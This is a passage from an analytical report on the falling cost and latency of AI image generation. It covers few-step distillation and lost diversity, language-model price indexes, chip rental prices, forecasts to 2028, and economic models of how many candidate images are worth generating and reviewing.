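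Developers can also store each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 6 billion parameters takes up 12 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and six at eight bits. The shorter numbers move through the chip faster, though rounding too far damages the picture. The two-step version of Z-Image, however, needs twice the storage because it uses two copies of the network. A data centre can put each copy on a different chip, but someone with a single graphics card may not have room for both.

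Another method, caching, reuses part of one step's work in the next, since neighbouring steps in a 50-step run do almost the same calculation. A model distilled to four steps changes the picture much more at each step, so there is less to reuse. Multiplying the savings from caching and distillation together would therefore overstate the total.

Newer chips do each calculation faster, and usually with less electricity, but they don't change how many calculations an image needs, so their gains add to those from reducing that number. Better software helps in the same way. For example, Z-Image-Turbo generates an image in under a second on Nvidia's H800 only with two speed-up tools switched on.

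### Spending the savings on planning and search

Although drawing an image now takes less computation, some systems do more work before and after that step. OpenAI's Images 2.0, from April 2026, was the company's first image model with built-in reasoning. According to The Next Web, it researches the prompt and plans the composition before drawing.

GPT Image 2.6's complexity setting controls this planning and is high by default. OpenAI recommends the low level for narrow edits, such as changing a background, and the high level for dense text or intricate layouts. It warns that more planning can introduce unwanted changes.

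Z-Image can be small partly because a separate language model also helps plan the image. With only 6 billion parameters, Z-Image contains little knowledge of the world, so Alibaba's team added the language model to rewrite the prompt first. When a user gave map coordinates, a version without a reasoning stage printed the coordinates on the picture. With reasoning, the language model identified the location as West Lake, and the image model drew the lake. Some of the computation that the small image model saves moves to the language model.

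*GenRouter* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares drawing a picture once with using one such system, GEMS, which plans, draws, checks the result and redraws if necessary, whatever the prompt. Both methods used Z-Image-Turbo to draw. On WISE, a test that requires knowledge of the world, GEMS raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81 and added $24.63 in language model fees. On DPG-Bench, where the prompts already describe the picture in detail, it raised the score only from 85.0 to 86.0 and added $46.33 in fees.

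Chen and colleagues' program reads each prompt and chooses how much planning to do. On a mixed set of 500 prompts, the most elaborate procedure took 8.8 hours and cost $6.27, or about 1.3 cents per prompt. Their program got practically the same score in 1.8 hours for $1.37, or about 0.3 cents per prompt. If the system handled the prompts one after another, the waits were about 63 and 13 seconds per prompt. These figures exclude generating the image, which takes Z-Image-Turbo less than a second and cost about half a cent in late 2025. Even with selective planning, the user waits much longer for the language model than for the image.

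Another use for the saved computation is *inference-time search*, in which a program makes many candidates from different starting noise, scores them automatically and delivers the best. Making twelve candidates with an eight-pass model takes 96 passes, about as many as Z-Image's slow base model needed for one picture, and scoring them takes more computation. A company that uses its savings this way could deliver better pictures without reducing the computation per picture delivered.

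The search can only be as good as its automatic judge. Feng and colleagues trained a generator against a single picture-recognition network until that network rated its output almost as close to real photographs as other real photographs were. Its lizards were then hard to tell from photographs, but its typewriters still had impossible keyboards. Picking the best of twelve pictures optimizes against the judge much less than training against it for a thousand rounds, but any fault the judge misses can still end up in the winning picture.

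### What few-step models lose

Early four-step student models often produced images with blurred textures or shifted colours, and *Phased DMD* (2025) describes a trade-off in the attempts to fix this. The original distribution matching method lost fine detail. Its successor, DMD2, which adds an adversarial network, restored the detail but made images from the same prompt more alike.

Tang and colleagues measured that similarity by making ten pictures for each of 100 prompts, converting each picture to a list of numbers with DINOv3, a picture-recognition network, and comparing every pair. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity, so ten identical pictures would score 0. They scored the video model with an older network on different prompts, so its figures are comparable only with each other.

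| Model | Slow original | Four-step student | Loss | Student after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 20% | 0.294 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 17% | 0.328 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.242 | 0.158 | 35% | 0.234 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | 0.501 | 0.337 | 33% | 0.429 |

Distribution matching helps explain the loss of variety. Training penalizes a student model for making pictures that the teacher would rarely make, but not for leaving out pictures that the teacher makes often. The student can therefore do well by producing only a few safe compositions.

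Tang and colleagues found that most of the variety disappears in the first step. When they used the slow teacher for that part of the path in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and left the other three steps unchanged, diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.312, higher than the teacher's own score. This fits the pixel example, in which the first moves determine whether the result will be black or white. Their fix, ReSeed, adds a small correction to the first step only and lengthens the computation by less than half a percent.

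The repair lowered scores from programs that predict human preference by up to 2.8 percent on the two Stable Diffusion models, and their pictures matched the prompt slightly less well. It also reduced the measured movement in the video model's clips by more than a third. A higher diversity score doesn't guarantee more useful candidates, because a picture that ignores part of the prompt also counts as different.

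Other researchers have reported smaller losses of variety. In *SenseFlow* (2025), one measure of diversity differed by only 1 or 2 percent between the methods compared. A second measure fell from 0.0985 to 0.0802 for a model based on Stable Diffusion XL. The paper calls this a slight decrease, but it is 19 percent. In Tang and colleagues' table, even the first type of measure fell by 18 percent for SenseFlow's own FLUX.1 student. How much variety a student loses seems to depend on the model and the measure, but I can't find a measure in these tests that consistently favours the student.

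Cutting from eight steps to two reduces variety further. On OneIG's diversity scale, the eight-step Z-Image-Turbo scored 13.85 and Liu and colleagues' two-step model scored 11.75, although the two were nearly equal in overall quality.

Blind votes on single pictures can't reveal this loss of variety. In all three of Tang and colleagues' image comparisons, a preference program scored the fast student's pictures slightly above the slow teacher's. A voter who sees one picture from each model would probably agree, without seeing that the student's next nine pictures look much the same. Someone who generates ten candidates to choose from does notice the similarity, which makes the extra attempts less useful.

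### What remains at one pass

Once a model needs only one pass, the time for that pass is the minimum generation time. On Tang and colleagues' hardware, one pass would take 37 milliseconds for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 253 milliseconds for FLUX.1 dev and about a second for a clip from Wan2.1, a small video model. These times cover only the main network.

Text processing is one of the things they leave out. *Embedding Prediction Helps Image Generation* (2026) explains that a model either encodes the prompt once with a separate network or processes the prompt and picture together. In Park and colleagues' model, the separate text network has 341 million parameters and the image network has 258 million. Running the text network once adds little computation when the image network runs 100 times, but it matters much more when the image network runs only once. A program can reuse the encoded prompt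 for any number of candidates, but it has to encode the prompt again when the user changes the wording.

Park and colleagues' tests on robot videos allow a rough estimate of the time spent on work other than the model's passes. Their one-pass model took 19 milliseconds per frame and a 32-step model took 322, so using one thirty-second as many passes made generation only 17 times faster. If a pass takes the same time in both models, each pass takes about 10 milliseconds and other work, such as decoding, takes about 9. The times for a second set of videos, 23 and 445 milliseconds, also give about 9 milliseconds for other work.

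A commercial service also takes time to receive the request, find a free chip, screen the prompt and the finished picture for forbidden content, and send the file. Providers rarely publish how long each step takes, but OpenAI's waiting times suggest that drawing is a small part of the total. In Segmind's test of GPT Image 2.5 Flare, 13 seconds of the wait were fixed, so instant drawing would have shortened the wait for a low-quality square image by only about one second. Most of the time OpenAI saved in version 2.6, which has a six-second minimum, must therefore have come from something other than faster drawing.

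## Forecasts: how far the trends can be extended

Estimates of how much language model prices have fallen per year range from less than twofold to 900-fold. Researchers have studied these prices much more closely than image prices, so language models are the best comparison for forecasting the cost of generating images.

### Measuring the fall in language-model prices

For a given test score, Epoch AI took the models that each set a new lowest price for reaching it and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. On this fit, the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The median across six tests and many scores was 50-fold a year.

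*The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running a whole test instead of the price of a token. The researchers collected archived price pages from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens the model used. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

*Cost-of-Pass* tracked the price of one correct answer from May 2024 to February 2025. The researchers took the cheapest way of getting that answer, which could include paying a human expert, and fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum:

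cost = a × e^(−bt) + c

Here t is time in months, b sets how fast the cost falls and c is the minimum cost. The part of the cost above the minimum halved every 2.6 months on a set of competition mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on a harder one. On simple arithmetic and knowledge questions, the cost dropped sharply after the first few releases and then levelled off.

Du compiled 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020 and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents in February 2025, a 600-fold fall, or about fourfold a year. Yet Du's halving times for the economy and mid tiers imply falls of less than twofold a year. The two rates differ mostly because Du defined the tiers partly by price. A model priced far enough below its rivals moves into a lower tier, so no single tier's trend includes the whole fall.

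Economists who build price indexes usually find slower price declines. The simplest index, a matched-model index, follows each product's price from month to month. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) calculated one from list prices for text and code models and found that prices fell only 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The method misses most progress because sellers rarely reprice a model after launch. For example, GPT Image 2 kept its old price when the cheaper GPT Image 2.5 arrived, so a matched-model index would show no change.

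A hedonic index instead estimates how price depends on quality and date together:

log(price) = constant + b × quality + month effect

The month effect measures how the price of a given quality changes over time. Zhu combined 4,605 test scores into one quality scale and found that this price fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

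In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) built a hedonic price index from weekly records on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. The index, which gives more weight to heavily used models and adjusts for speed, fell 71 percent a year from early 2024 to October 2026. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports a fall of nearly 80 percent over the 27 months to April 2026, or about half each year.

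| Study | Period | What stays fixed | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | 2021 to early 2025 | Score on one test | 9- to 900-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Apr 2024 to Oct 2025 | Score, counting all tokens used | 5- to 10-fold |
| *Cost-of-Pass* | May 2024 to Feb 2025 | One correct answer in mathematics | 3.2- and 24.5-fold |
| Du | 2020 to 2026 | Market tier | 1.6- and 1.9-fold |
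| OECD | Jan 2024 to Apr 2026 | Quality index | 2-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Early 2024 to Oct 2026 | Estimated capability, speed and other features | 3.4-fold |
| Zhu | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | Estimated capability | 1.7-fold |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Epoch AI's highest estimate, a price decline of almost 900-fold a year, is based on only four models, the minimum it required for a trend. The estimate tracks the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions. That price was $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, then $6.00, then $2.19, and finally 12 cents in December with Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. Without Phi 4, the same calculation gives a decline of about 31-fold a year.

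The rate of decline also depends on the score chosen. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. One likely reason is that the trend for a high score starts when only one or two companies can reach it and can charge high prices.

Some of the fall in price is therefore a one-time loss of profit margin. Du dates a break in the price trend to May 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level quality from $30 to $5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. When DeepSeek later released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it charged 55 cents, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that the difference reflected market power, since no company could profitably charge 55 cents if such models were inherently expensive to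 run.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate margins from efficiency by looking at models with published weights. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The researchers divided the price trend for these models by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remainder, about threefold a year, to better methods. They warn that price cuts from competition stop once a market reaches its competitive price.

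The years studied also differ. When Epoch AI excluded models released before 2024, its median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold. Zhu applied a similar cheapest-model method to 2025 and early 2026 and found a much slower decline. The lowest price fell 37 percent a year for models above a middling capability level and 57 percent for those above a high one. Zhu's main index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

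The price of a token can fall while the price of a finished job rises. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, estimates that models generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task as they did seven years earlier. In response, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so tasks that are expensive now may become cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold a year, based on the cost of completed tasks. Zhu could not establish any fall in cost per task, but that analysis could not test the 13-fold figure because it had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and covered 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

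Image prices show the same trap, since GPT Image 2 cost less per token than its predecessor but more per high-quality square picture.

### What carries over to images

The finding most likely to carry over is that prices fall when new models arrive rather than through cuts to existing ones. The main exception so far is Veo 3, whose price Google cut within two months of opening it to developers. Sellers of language models sometimes raise the prices of existing models. On OpenRouter, according to Zhang and colleagues, the use-weighted price of models already on sale rose about 11 percent a year because low launch prices ended for two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

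The lack of a price trend at the top of the market will probably continue too. In Du's data, the date explains only 3 percent of the variation in the prices of flagship models. OpenAI's most expensive square picture costs about ten times as much as it did in 2022. A seller whose costs fall can keep the price the same and offer a better picture.

Quality is harder to compare. The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a database of AI prices, rates image models by rescaling Artificial Analysis' Elo scores to a 0–1 range. A hedonic index based on these scores depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Zhu tested this for language models by removing six benchmarks that had possibly leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, but in one version of the index the estimated yearly price decline shrank from 59 to 32 percent. Image scores based on votes about taste could produce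 errors at least that large.

A few kinds of image quality have a natural threshold, such as whether a picture passes for a photograph. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults correctly identified pictures from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time for models released since 2025. Guessing would give 50 percent. Buyers who only need a picture to pass for a photograph can now choose among several models by price, but there is no such threshold for a particular style or mood.

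The gain from few-step generation will not repeat. The number of passes fell from 100 in 2022 to two in 2026, a 50-fold reduction, or about 2.7-fold a year. Going from two passes to one would save at most another factor of two, or about 1.2-fold a year over the next four years. Any further savings will have to come from smaller networks and better chips.

Smaller networks have already helped both kinds of model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, about one-eighteenth of the total, and Z-Image did well against a rival with more than five times as many parameters. Neither example shows how much further networks can shrink.

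Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of input tokens fell almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens in the text market. This is less encouraging for image generation, where a one-sentence prompt produces hundreds or thousands of output tokens.

### Chip rents rose in 2026

Rent for AI chips rose in 2026, although most forecasts of falling prices assume that computing gets cheaper. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reports that Nebius, which rents out chips, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17 to 21 percent starting October 1.

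The increases were larger for some buyers. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a software-written brief on Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that rent for the B300 chip is more than 60 percent above its launch level and that customers renewing multi-year contracts for older chips paid twice the original price. The brief is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Nebius' increases.

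The brief also gives the explanation of Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, that the cost of a token had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May and customers responded by using so much more computing that cloud companies ran at full capacity. This rebound in use feeds back into price. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If rents rose anyway, demand must have grown even faster.

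The rent someone pays for a GPU depends on which market they use. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed deals for Nvidia's H100 averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. Because the two prices moved in opposite directions that week, a single week's change is weak evidence of the trend.

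Chip rental is a small part of the price of a still picture. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 costs 0.08 cents a second. Z-Image-Turbo makes a picture in less than a second on a similar chip, and its pictures sold for about half a cent each in late 2025. If the chip is always busy, doubling the rent would add less than 0.08 cents to a picture. The calculation may not hold for OpenAI's or Google's models, since neither company publishes how much computing a picture takes.

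Video is more exposed to rising rents. One pass of the small video model Wan2.1 took about a second in Tang and colleagues' tests. At the same rent, 100 passes would cost about 8 cents and four passes 0.3 cents. A doubling of rents would matter to a company still running a slow video model or one much larger than Wan2.1.

People who run models at home face higher prices too. According to the DoNews brief, Gigabyte and Asus raised their cost prices for graphics cards such as the RTX 5080 from November.

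### A back-test from November 2024

One way to test a forecasting method is to apply it to old data. Suppose someone in November 2024 had OpenAI's image prices for the previous two years and wanted to predict prices in November 2026. The simplest method assumes that prices will change over the next two years as they did over the previous two.

| Method | Forecast for Nov 2026 | Price in autumn 2026 | Error |
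|---|---|---|---|
| Follow DALL-E 2's own price, which stayed at 2 cents | 2 cents | 0.6 cents | 3.3 times too high |
| Start from DALL-E 2's 2 cents and assume a tenfold fall each year | 0.02 cents | 0.6 cents | 30 times too low |
| Follow the top-tier price, which rose from 2 to 8 cents | 32 cents | about 21 cents | 1.5 times too high |

The first forecast failed for the same reason matched-model indexes do. DALL-E 2's price contained no information about the cheaper and better models that would replace it.

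The second forecast borrowed its rate from language models. The venture capital firm a16z estimated in 2024 that the price of text of a given quality fell about tenfold a year. Image prices did not follow that trend. OpenAI's cheapest square image still uses 200 tokens at $30 per million, so its price could not fall unless the company changed the rate or the token count. Several of the savings from faster image generation also went into planning and better images.

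The third came closest, but partly by luck, because with only two models to go on, the forecast depended on the choice of starting date. A forecast based only on the first year, when the price quadrupled, would have been $1.28, and one based only on the second year, when the price did not change, would have been 8 cents.

The test covers only one company, so it may understate the fall in price. Z-Image-Turbo cost about half a cent an image in late 2025. If voters rated its images as highly as those from GPT Image 1's high setting, which cost 16.7 cents each in April 2025, the price of that quality fell 33-fold in less than a year. If they rated them lower, the fall was smaller. A fair test would need dated votes and prices for every seller.

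Latency can't be tested in the same way because the record of waiting times starts only in 2025. In a shorter test, extending the rise in Segmind's average wait from GPT Image 1 to GPT Image 2 would have predicted a wait of about a minute by September 2026, but the two versions of GPT Image 2.5 took 14 and 22 seconds.

### A forecast for September 2028

The ranges below are judgements based on these records. They apply to a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, and each holds only if the assumption beside it is true.

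| Quantity | September 2026 | September 2028 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-quality price: a picture as good as GPT Image 2.5's at high | 5.3 cents | 0.3 to 2.4 cents | New models keep undercutting old ones, and chip rents no more than double |
| Top-tier price: the best picture on sale | about 21 cents | 10 to 40 cents | Sellers spend most savings on quality |
| Latency of a quick draft | under 20 seconds | 1 to 6 seconds | Providers shorten queueing, screening and delivery |
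| Latency of the best picture | about a minute | 10 to 60 seconds | Models keep planning before they draw |

The fixed-quality range assumes that prices fall 1.5- to fourfold a year. The slow end is close to the rate for 2022-level pictures from OpenAI, and the fast end is slightly above the rate that Zhang and colleagues found for text. Reaching 0.3 cents would require more competition but no new scientific advance, because even that price is several times the computing cost of a small model such as Z-Image-Turbo. If no cheaper model of that quality appeared, as none did for text in the first half of 2026, the price would stay at 5.3 cents.

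The forecast for the top-tier price ranges from about half the current price to about double. That price has risen about 40% a year since DALL-E 3, and two more years at that rate would bring it to roughly 40 cents. A price war among the leading companies could push it below 10 cents, much as DeepSeek's entry drove down prices for reasoning models.

Drafts could reach their forecast range well before 2028, since OpenAI already advertises six seconds for version 2.6 and drawing the image probably takes little of that time. The wait for the best pictures depends more on how long buyers will let the model plan, though Chen and colleagues' program removed most of the planning time by planning only when it helped.

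Data on video prices is too sparse to forecast a range, with little available beyond Google's 2025 cuts. Computation can be reduced further in video models than in image models, but the cost of video generation depends more on chip rents.

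## Economic theory: how many attempts are worth making

A 90 percent price cut lets a designer make ten times as many pictures for the same money. Whether the extra pictures are worth making depends on how much each one adds and how long it takes to judge. Economists and product-design researchers modelled this choice long before image generators existed, for companies testing prototypes and people looking for jobs. In these models every attempt costs something, nobody knows its quality in advance, and the searcher uses only the best one.

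### Creation as repeated draws

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, describe creative work as a series of random draws followed by a choice, a model they credit to Dahan and Mendelson. Having an idea is like drawing a numbered ticket from a box, where the number is the idea's quality. The quality of the ticket a group ends up with depends on the average in the box, how widely the numbers vary, how many tickets the group draws, and how well it can judge which is best.

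Variance helps because the group can discard the bad ideas. Most companies would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 merely good ones. A factory would rather have 100 good units, since it has to scrap the bad ones.

All four factors also apply to image generation. A better model or prompt raises average quality, cheaper generation allows more attempts, and more varied prompts increase the variance. Discernment depends on who is judging and how long they look.

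### An experiment with 443 product ideas

Girotra and colleagues tested the model on 44 students from a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania. Groups of four had 30 minutes to think of products for a sporting goods company or a maker of dormitory furnishings. Each group worked once as a team for the full 30 minutes and once in a "hybrid" format, with ten minutes alone and then 20 together. The group then had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas.

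Separate panels then rated all 443 ideas on a ten-point scale. At least 20 business students judged each idea's commercial value, and at least 44 other students said how likely they were to buy the product.

| | Team | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group in 30 minutes | 11.8 | 28.5 |
| Average commercial value, all ideas | 4.52 | 4.79 |
| Average commercial value, five best ideas | 5.18 | 6.03 |
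| Average commercial value, five ideas the group chose | 4.77 | 4.63 |
| Rank correlation between the group's ranking and the panel's | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The hybrid groups had 2.4 times as many ideas as the teams (described in the paper as "about three times"), and their best ideas were clearly better. But the five ideas they chose scored no better than their average idea, and the difference from the teams' choices was not statistically significant. On the buyers' ratings, the hybrid groups' choices did beat the teams' by 0.32 points, compared with a 0.90-point advantage for their five best ideas.

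A rank correlation of 1 means that a group ranked its ideas in the same order as the panel, and 0 means no relation. No group structure scored above 0.2. The students were judging their own ideas, which may have made them less accurate, and there were only 11 groups. People choosing among finished pictures may do better, since they can see the result.

### A formula for the best of several pictures

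If quality follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, the model reduces to one line:

expected quality of the chosen picture = average + discernment × standard deviation × m(n)

The standard deviation measures how far pictures typically are from the average. Discernment is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, from 0 to 1. The last term, m(n), is the expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 4 draws to 16 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

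The judge's discernment multiplies the gain because the highest score reflects both quality and luck. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, a picture that scores two standard deviations above average is, on average, only one standard deviation above average in quality.

The formula holds only if the number of draws is fixed in advance, the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, and a single picture is chosen at the end. Girotra and colleagues' proofs use a different family of distributions, which affects spending, as the worked example shows.

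### A worked example

Suppose a picture costs 4 cents to generate and a reviewer paid $60 an hour looks at it for five seconds, which costs 8.3 cents, for a total of 12.3 cents per candidate. Suppose also that a picture one standard deviation better than average is worth $20 more to the client and that the reviewer's discernment is 0.5. Then one standard deviation of judged quality, and so each unit of m(n), is worth $10.

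The reviewer should keep going until one more candidate adds less value than it costs. The 34th adds 12.3 cents, so the search should end there. The table shows what happens when the generation price falls by 90 percent.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Generation price | 4.0 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Judging cost | 8.3 cents | 8.3 cents |
| Cost per candidate | 12.3 cents | 8.7 cents |
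| Best number of candidates | 34 | 45 |
| Spent on generation | $1.36 | $0.18 |
| Spent on judging | $2.83 | $3.75 |
| Gain over an average picture, before costs | $20.95 | $22.08 |
| Gain after costs | $16.75 | $18.15 |

A tenfold price cut thus justifies only a third more candidates. Even if generation were free, the best number would rise only to 47, because the reviewer's time would still cost 8.3 cents a picture.

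The rebound is still large once the reviewer's time is included. If the number of candidates had stayed at 34, the total bill would have fallen by $1.22. It falls by only 26 cents because the other 96 cents are spent on 11 more candidates, mostly on reviewing them. Those 11 candidates add 17 cents to the gain after costs, so nearly all the benefit of the price cut comes from paying less for the first 34.

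Speeding up judging would have a larger effect. If the reviewer needed half a second per picture instead of five and generation still cost 4 cents, the best number of attempts would rise to about 77.

### What better discernment is worth

The next table repeats the calculation for reviewers of differing discernment. The first row uses the hybrid groups' rank correlation from the experiment.

| Discernment | Best number at 12.3 cents | Gain after costs | Best number at 8.7 cents | Gain after costs |
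|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13 | $3.73 | 17 | $4.26 |
| 0.50 | 34 | $16.75 | 45 | $18.15 |
| 0.60 | 39 | $21.00 | 53 | $22.63 |
| 1.00 | 62 | $38.99 | 84 | $41.56 |

Raising discernment from 0.50 to 0.60 is worth $4.25 at the old price, three times the value of the price cut. Raising it to about 0.53 would be worth as much as the price cut. People with poor discernment should make fewer candidates, since they are more likely to pass over the good ones.

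Looking longer at fewer pictures can be more profitable. If spending ten seconds on each picture instead of five raised discernment to 0.60, the best number of pictures to make would fall from 34 to 25, but the gain after costs would rise from $16.75 to $18.42. Experiments are needed to measure how much people's discernment improves with time.

The results also depend on how common exceptional pictures are. Girotra and colleagues use extreme-value distributions, which fit their data on idea quality in real organisations reasonably well. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a longer upper tail than the bell curve. If judged quality followed it, with the same $10 standard deviation, the best number of attempts would be 63 before the price cut and 89 after. Total spending would be about $7.80 in both cases, so the rebound would use up the whole saving. With a still longer tail, spending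 would rise as the cost fell. Someone hoping for one extraordinary image therefore has more reason to keep generating than someone who needs a decent product shot.

### When to stop

Someone who looks at candidates one at a time can stop when a good one turns up. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best way to do this in a model where each candidate is a closed box that costs something to open and contains an unknown reward. The searcher can open as many boxes as she likes but keeps only one reward.

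Weitzman gave each box a *reservation price*, the reward in hand at which the searcher would be indifferent between opening that box and stopping. If there is no delay, it is the value z that solves

cost of opening the box = expected amount by which its reward exceeds z

where a reward below z counts as an excess of zero. The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price first and stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation prices of all the closed boxes. If the boxes are identical, the rule is simply to stop at the first reward above z.

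A lower search cost raises z, which makes people pickier. In the worked example, the reviewer should stop at the first picture judged to be at least $18.58 better than average. The price cut raises that threshold to $19.90, and the share of pictures that clear it falls from about one in 32 to one in 43. Each threshold also equals the gain after costs, so searching one picture at a time beats a fixed batch by almost $2 when there is no wait.

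Weitzman also showed that the option that is best on average isn't always the one to try first. In his example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |
| Value if developed alone, at 10% interest | 55.5 | 19.7 |
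| Reservation price | about 56 | about 58 |

Although Alpha is cheaper, faster and better on average, the company should try Omega first, because success would end the search and failure would still leave Alpha available. By the same logic, a designer with a safe prompt and a risky one may do better to try the risky one first.

The rule changes if the searcher can take a box without opening it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) analyses this case. Taking a closed box saves the inspection cost, though its contents may disappoint. For pictures, this means publishing the first result unseen. At the prices in the worked example, publishing a single unseen picture is the best choice when a standard deviation of judged quality is worth less than about 26 cents. That could well be true of filler images for a low-traffic web page. The calculation leaves out the chance of an embarrassing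 picture, which is often the main reason to look.

### In batches or one at a time

Waiting can make a batch more profitable than searching one attempt at a time. If the reviewer sits idle during a 22-second wait, each wait costs 37 cents, and searching one at a time gains only $12.65 after costs, compared with $16.38 for a batch of 34 with a single wait. Searching one at a time is more profitable only when the wait is shorter than about four and a half seconds.

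Most people work in rounds, with several candidates in each. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out how large the rounds should be. In their model, exactly one of N designs is right, and testing a design shows whether it is the right one. Testing all the designs at once saves time, but the tests made alongside the right one are wasted.

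If all the designs are equally likely to be right, each round should be smaller than the one before. The difference, in number of designs, is

cost of one wait ÷ cost of one test

Suppose a designer has 20 ideas for a picture, one of which will suit the client. If each test costs 12.3 cents and each round's 30-second wait costs 50 cents, each round should contain about four fewer ideas than the last, or roughly 11, then 7, then 2. The table shows how the size of the first round changes when prices or waits fall.

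| Cost per test | Wait | Ideas in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 cents | 30 seconds | 11 |
| 8.7 cents | 30 seconds | 12 |
| 12.3 cents | 5 seconds | 5 |
| 8.7 cents | 5 seconds | 6 |

Cheaper tests favour larger rounds. Loch and colleagues give the example of drug companies, which used to test perhaps five to ten compounds at a time and moved to hundreds or thousands once testing became far cheaper. They use carmakers to show that shorter waits for results favour smaller rounds. Carmakers got simulations that returned results almost at once, which favours a quick series of tests, each building on the last.

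Image generation has become cheaper and faster, so theory alone can't predict whether people will ask for bigger grids or have longer conversations with the model. In the example, though, cutting the wait matters much more than cutting the price, because most of the cost of a test is the reviewer's time.

Unreliable tests complicate the choice between parallel and sequential testing. Loch and colleagues concluded in a 1999 manuscript that such tests favour parallel testing, because each round teaches the designer less, but they gave the opposite conclusion in the abstract of the published version.

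### Where the model of random draws fails

Images made from one prompt resemble each other, so they are not independent draws. Girotra and colleagues expected similar ideas to be similar in quality as well. Suppose half the variance in quality comes from the prompt and half from the starting noise. Repeating one prompt then samples only the variance from the noise. The remaining differences are also harder to see, so the reviewer's discernment falls from 0.50 to 0.38 if their errors stay the same size. The best number of candidates drops from 34 to 19, and the gain after costs from $16.75 to about $7.50.

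Few-step models may add to the problem, since Tang and colleagues found that these models produced more similar pictures from one prompt than slower models did. Similar-looking pictures can still differ in quality, so the finding doesn't show how much the variance in quality falls. The remedy in either case is to spread attempts over several prompts, styles or models.

People also improve their prompts as they work, which raises the average quality of the pictures. In the worked example, rewriting the prompt to make the average picture half a standard deviation better would be worth $10. Gaining the same $10 by generating more candidates would take about 600 of them instead of 34. A user who learns something useful from each round should therefore generate few pictures per round and revise the prompt often.

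In the idea experiment, Girotra and colleagues scored how closely each idea resembled the one before it. They found that ideas that built on earlier ones were no better, and by one measure worse, which is a reason for caution about revision. But those students were reacting to untested suggestions, whereas someone revising a prompt can see what the last version produced.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model this kind of step-by-step improvement. In each round, a worker spots something to improve with probability γ and gains M from improving it. The work ends when the worker sees nothing more to do. The expected total is

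V = γM ÷ (1 − γ)

Someone with γ = 0.8 makes four improvements on average, and someone with γ = 0.9 makes nine. If a tool doubles M, the value of each improvement, from $1 to $2, it adds an average of $4 to the first person's result and $9 to the second's. The economists call the ability that γ measures *opportunity judgment*, and in their model a tool always makes it more valuable.

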